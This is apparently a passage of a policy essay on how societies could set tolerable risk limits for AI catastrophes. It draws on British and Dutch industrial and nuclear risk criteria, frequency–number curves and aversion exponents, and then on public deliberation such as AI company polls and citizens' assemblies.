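| Yearly risk of death | What the figure is for | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face | About the highest risk that such groups ordinarily accept |
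| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | The Hinkley Point inquiry proposed it, and new stations could broadly achieve it |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Adds very little to the ordinary risks of life |

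The public limit is the highest risk a plant may pose. An operator that meets it must still make the plant safer if the risk exceeds one in a million, until the cost of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

HSE took most of these figures from risks people already ran but may never have agreed to, which is also a weakness of Starr's method. HSE said that the final judgment belonged to Parliament and the public, and it invited comments on the 1988 version. But only 24 organizations and individuals had sent any by that July, according to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary proceedings. The Hinkley Point inquiry had more effect, leading HSE to adopt a benchmark for new stations ten times stricter than the general limit.

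The Dutch limit on the risk of death for homes and schools near hazardous industrial plants is one in a million a year. A person who faced this maximum risk all the time would lose about one day of life expectancy. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a university textbook, explains that limits on individual risk exist for fairness, so that nobody bears a disproportionate share of the risk.

Dutch engineers working on flood protection reached the same figure by a different method. They started from a young man's yearly risk of dying in traffic, about 1 in 10,000, and adjusted it for how freely people choose a risk and how much they benefit from it. Mountaineers choose their risk and enjoy the benefit, so the engineers allowed them 100 times the traffic risk. People living beside a factory do neither, so their limit is one hundredth of the traffic risk, or 1 in a million. On this scale, the limit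 for an AI catastrophe would be close to the factory limit for people who don't use AI, though someone whose life a model had helped to save might argue for a higher one.

Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, found that even identical numerical criteria for risk did not necessarily mean the same thing in Britain and the Netherlands, because the two countries' laws and histories differed. The resulting levels of risk were nevertheless very similar. An AI law that copied one of these criteria without the surrounding duties, inspections and penalties might produce quite different results.

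### Counting how many die at once

A limit on individual risk does not restrict how many people may die together. If a million people each face a yearly risk of one in a million, one might die each year on average, or all might die together once in a million years. Regulators distinguish these cases with a frequency–number curve, or F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people.

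For example, a chemical plant might have two possible accidents, one that would kill 10 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and another that would kill 1,000 and has a yearly chance of 1 in a million. At N = 10, the curve is at 1.01 in 10,000, because both accidents would kill at least 10 people. At N = 1,000, it falls to 1 in a million.

A regulator can then draw a limit line and require the curve to stay below it:

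F ≤ C/N^α.

The constant C sets the height of the line, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls. If α is 1, an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 100 times rarer. If α is 2, it must be 10,000 times rarer.

The Dutch line for industrial plants has C = 1/1,000 and α = 2. The imaginary plant would exceed it about tenfold at 10 deaths and a thousandfold at 1,000. A British study of transporting dangerous substances instead used α = 1. HSE explains that the study took its starting point, a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 500 deaths, from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. The plant would be well below that line but might still not have been acceptable, because the line marked where risk to a whole community became intolerable, and operators still had to reduce risks that fell below it. The Dutch line applies to a single plant, and local authorities may allow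 a plant to exceed it if they give reasons.

The slopes differ because the British study made no allowance for aversion to large accidents, while the Dutch chose a strong aversion. Danish EPA (2009) concluded that European practice was converging on a line as steep as the Dutch one. In the United States, the advisory committee's 1980 draft included a mild aversion, with a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths, but the NRC left it out of the final goals.

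No measurement of accidents could show which exponent is right, and Dutch policy is inconsistent. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, pointed out that the country's industrial criteria give extra weight to accidents with many deaths, while the cost-benefit analyses for its flood defenses count each death equally. Jongejan concluded that scientists can make the trade-offs clearer but have no superior knowledge of which risks everyone ought to accept.

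There are good reasons for some aversion to large accidents. HSE noted that, besides killing people, they disrupt society and raise questions about public accountability. But as with dreaded hazards, the extra money might save more lives elsewhere. If the wider damage is the concern, a regulator could count it directly and keep the exponent at 1.

The choice matters far more for AI because a catastrophe could be so much larger than any industrial accident. The British line allows a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for an accident that kills at least 1,000 people. The table starts there and extends the line with three exponents:

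| Deaths | α = 1 | α = 1.2 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 630 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 800 million (a tenth of humanity) | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 120 billion | 1 in 6.4 quadrillion |

For a pandemic that killed 10 million people, raising the exponent from 1 to 2 makes the limit 10,000 times stricter. For the largest disasters, the choice of exponent might not change whether the risk is acceptable. The median superforecaster's 2022 estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity works out to about 1 in 3,500 a year, which is over two million times the most lenient limit in the bottom row of the table.

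Nobody could show that a model met a limit of 1 in 8 billion. HSE warned against taking even one in a million literally for a reactor, although engineers can study a reactor's parts and calculate how they might fail. Regulators also set their limits for local accidents, and might well set different ones for a technology with much larger benefits. A limit extended this far is more useful for comparing dangers than for deciding whether a model passes.

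Extinction raises a further value question, because N counts only people who are alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between killing nobody and killing 99%, since extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who agrees would want the line to drop sharply at its far end, regardless of the exponent used for the rest of it.

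A society also has to decide whether a limit covers one model or all of them combined. HSE wrote that what mattered was the risk from the whole family of reactors. If 20 AI models each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly chance of at least one causing a catastrophe would be about 1 in 500. A government that wanted to keep the total at 1 in 10,000 would have to limit each model to about 1 in 200,000, and lower that limit whenever another developer added a model.

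### Combining analysis and deliberation

In all three countries, specialists did most of the work before the public saw a number. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended involving affected people much earlier. In its analytic–deliberative process, officials, specialists and affected groups first decide together what the problem is, which options to compare and which harms to study. Analysts then gather evidence and make estimates. The groups discuss the results, including the uncertainties, and can give the analysts new questions to study. The responsible agency makes the final decision, if necessary without a consensus.

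The order matters because early choices limit later ones. Suppose a government wanted a threshold for AI help with biological weapons. Under the usual approach, specialists would estimate the number of deaths and then ask the public to comment. Under the council's approach, nurses might first ask what would happen if hospitals ran out of staff, and vaccine researchers might ask how much useful work the safeguards would block. The specialists would then estimate those effects too. A group that joined only at the end could object that these effects were left out, but it would have no estimates to support its case.

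This process would also have helped with the lists of catastrophic harms, over which the public has had little influence. But it is slow, and whoever picks the groups can still shape the outcome. An organized industry can send well-briefed people to every meeting, while a farmer who has never used a chatbot probably doesn't know about the meetings.

### What AI deliberations have covered

Some people who work on AI thresholds accept that the public should help set them. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, two nonprofits and the EU's AI Office. According to the OECD's account, participants acknowledged that thresholds are full of value judgments and that putting a probability on a threshold can hide this. They called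 for continuous engagement with civil society and the public.

They disagreed about how much AI regulators can learn from older industries. Some pointed out that frontier models keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The history only partly supports that reply. Specialists were suggesting nuclear limits by 1967, but the first full method for estimating the risk of American reactors appeared in 1975, and the official goals followed in 1986.

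The people at the meeting were invited experts. Several AI companies have consulted larger groups, sometimes through a deliberative poll. This kind of poll surveys a representative sample of people before and after they read briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality | None named |
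| OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Priorities for AI safety | OpenAI promised only to consider the results |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model's behavior | Anthropic tested a model trained on them |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | 1,500 people in six countries | Chatbots and AI agents | None named |

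Most of these figures come from two supporters of public deliberation. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, writes as an organizer of the Meta forums, and Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), as a political theorist who advised an earlier OpenAI program. (They disagree about Meta's later forums. Siu's total for the two is 1,500 people, while Landemore says each had more than 1,000.)

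Siu writes that deliberation makes people better informed, and that participants were open to many uses of chatbots if companies told them enough. But neither she nor Landemore gives figures for how participants' views changed. The clearest result came from the Anthropic exercise, where the model trained on the public's principles was less biased in some areas. Even so, a small internal team wrote Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, with help from the model and some outside experts.

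No one in the four exercises was asked how likely a catastrophe could be before the risk became intolerable. The 2023 project with OpenAI came closest, but its participants chose between short statements and did not debate them. Nobody seems to have published the results of a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll on that question.

Landemore proposes a much larger process with three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and AI models would combine the answers into a draft within months. People would then debate the draft online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could change or replace the draft. A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence over several sessions and make recommendations.

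The first stage is technically possible. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week. But the plan is meant to produce general principles, which aren't exact enough to set a threshold.

### What an assembly could decide

An assembly could make the value judgments that a threshold requires. Its members could decide whether a disaster that kills a million people is a thousand times as bad as one that kills a thousand, or much worse than that. They could also decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit, and whether a developer must show that a model is safe or a regulator must show that it is dangerous. A legislature could then adopt their answers, and specialists could turn them into capability thresholds.

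An assembly of a hundred people chosen by lottery could not usefully decide whether Claude Mythos 5.2 can replace a world-leading weapons specialist. That decision requires knowledge of biology and of the tests, and the most informative evidence may be too dangerous to show the members. They could still question how the experts who assessed the model reached their conclusion.

Assembly members' lack of technical knowledge matters less for the value questions. Members may struggle with small probabilities, as survey respondents do, but an assembly has time for specialists to explain them. Organizers would have to choose the speakers carefully, since a single talk raised the Harvard audience's average estimate of the risk from AI.

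The most serious practical objection to public deliberation is that the organizers can control it. A company that runs a deliberation can choose the question, write the briefing and ignore the result. AI models that summarize the answers can add their own bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed. A public body could run the assembly instead, let opposing groups approve the briefing material, and promise beforehand to explain any recommendation it rejects. But governments don't always follow through. Ireland held a referendum on abortion after its citizens' assembly recommended one, while France weakened or dropped many of the proposals from its 2019–2020 climate convention.

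Assemblies are also too slow to respond to a sudden result like OpenAI's finding about Astra. But a society does not have to reconsider its tolerance for risk every time a company tests a model. An assembly could decide in advance what the limit is and what officials may do in an emergency, then meet again later to judge whether officials followed those decisions.

No existing assembly could speak for everyone exposed to the risk. Nuclear regulators had a milder version of this problem. HSE noted that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern Britain, yet it left those reactors out of its calculations. With AI, almost every country is exposed to risks from developers abroad, because a few countries host nearly all the frontier developers. A global assembly would represent more people, but Landemore expects its conclusions to have only the force of the Universal Declaration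 of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. People in other countries would still depend on the developers' home governments for binding limits.
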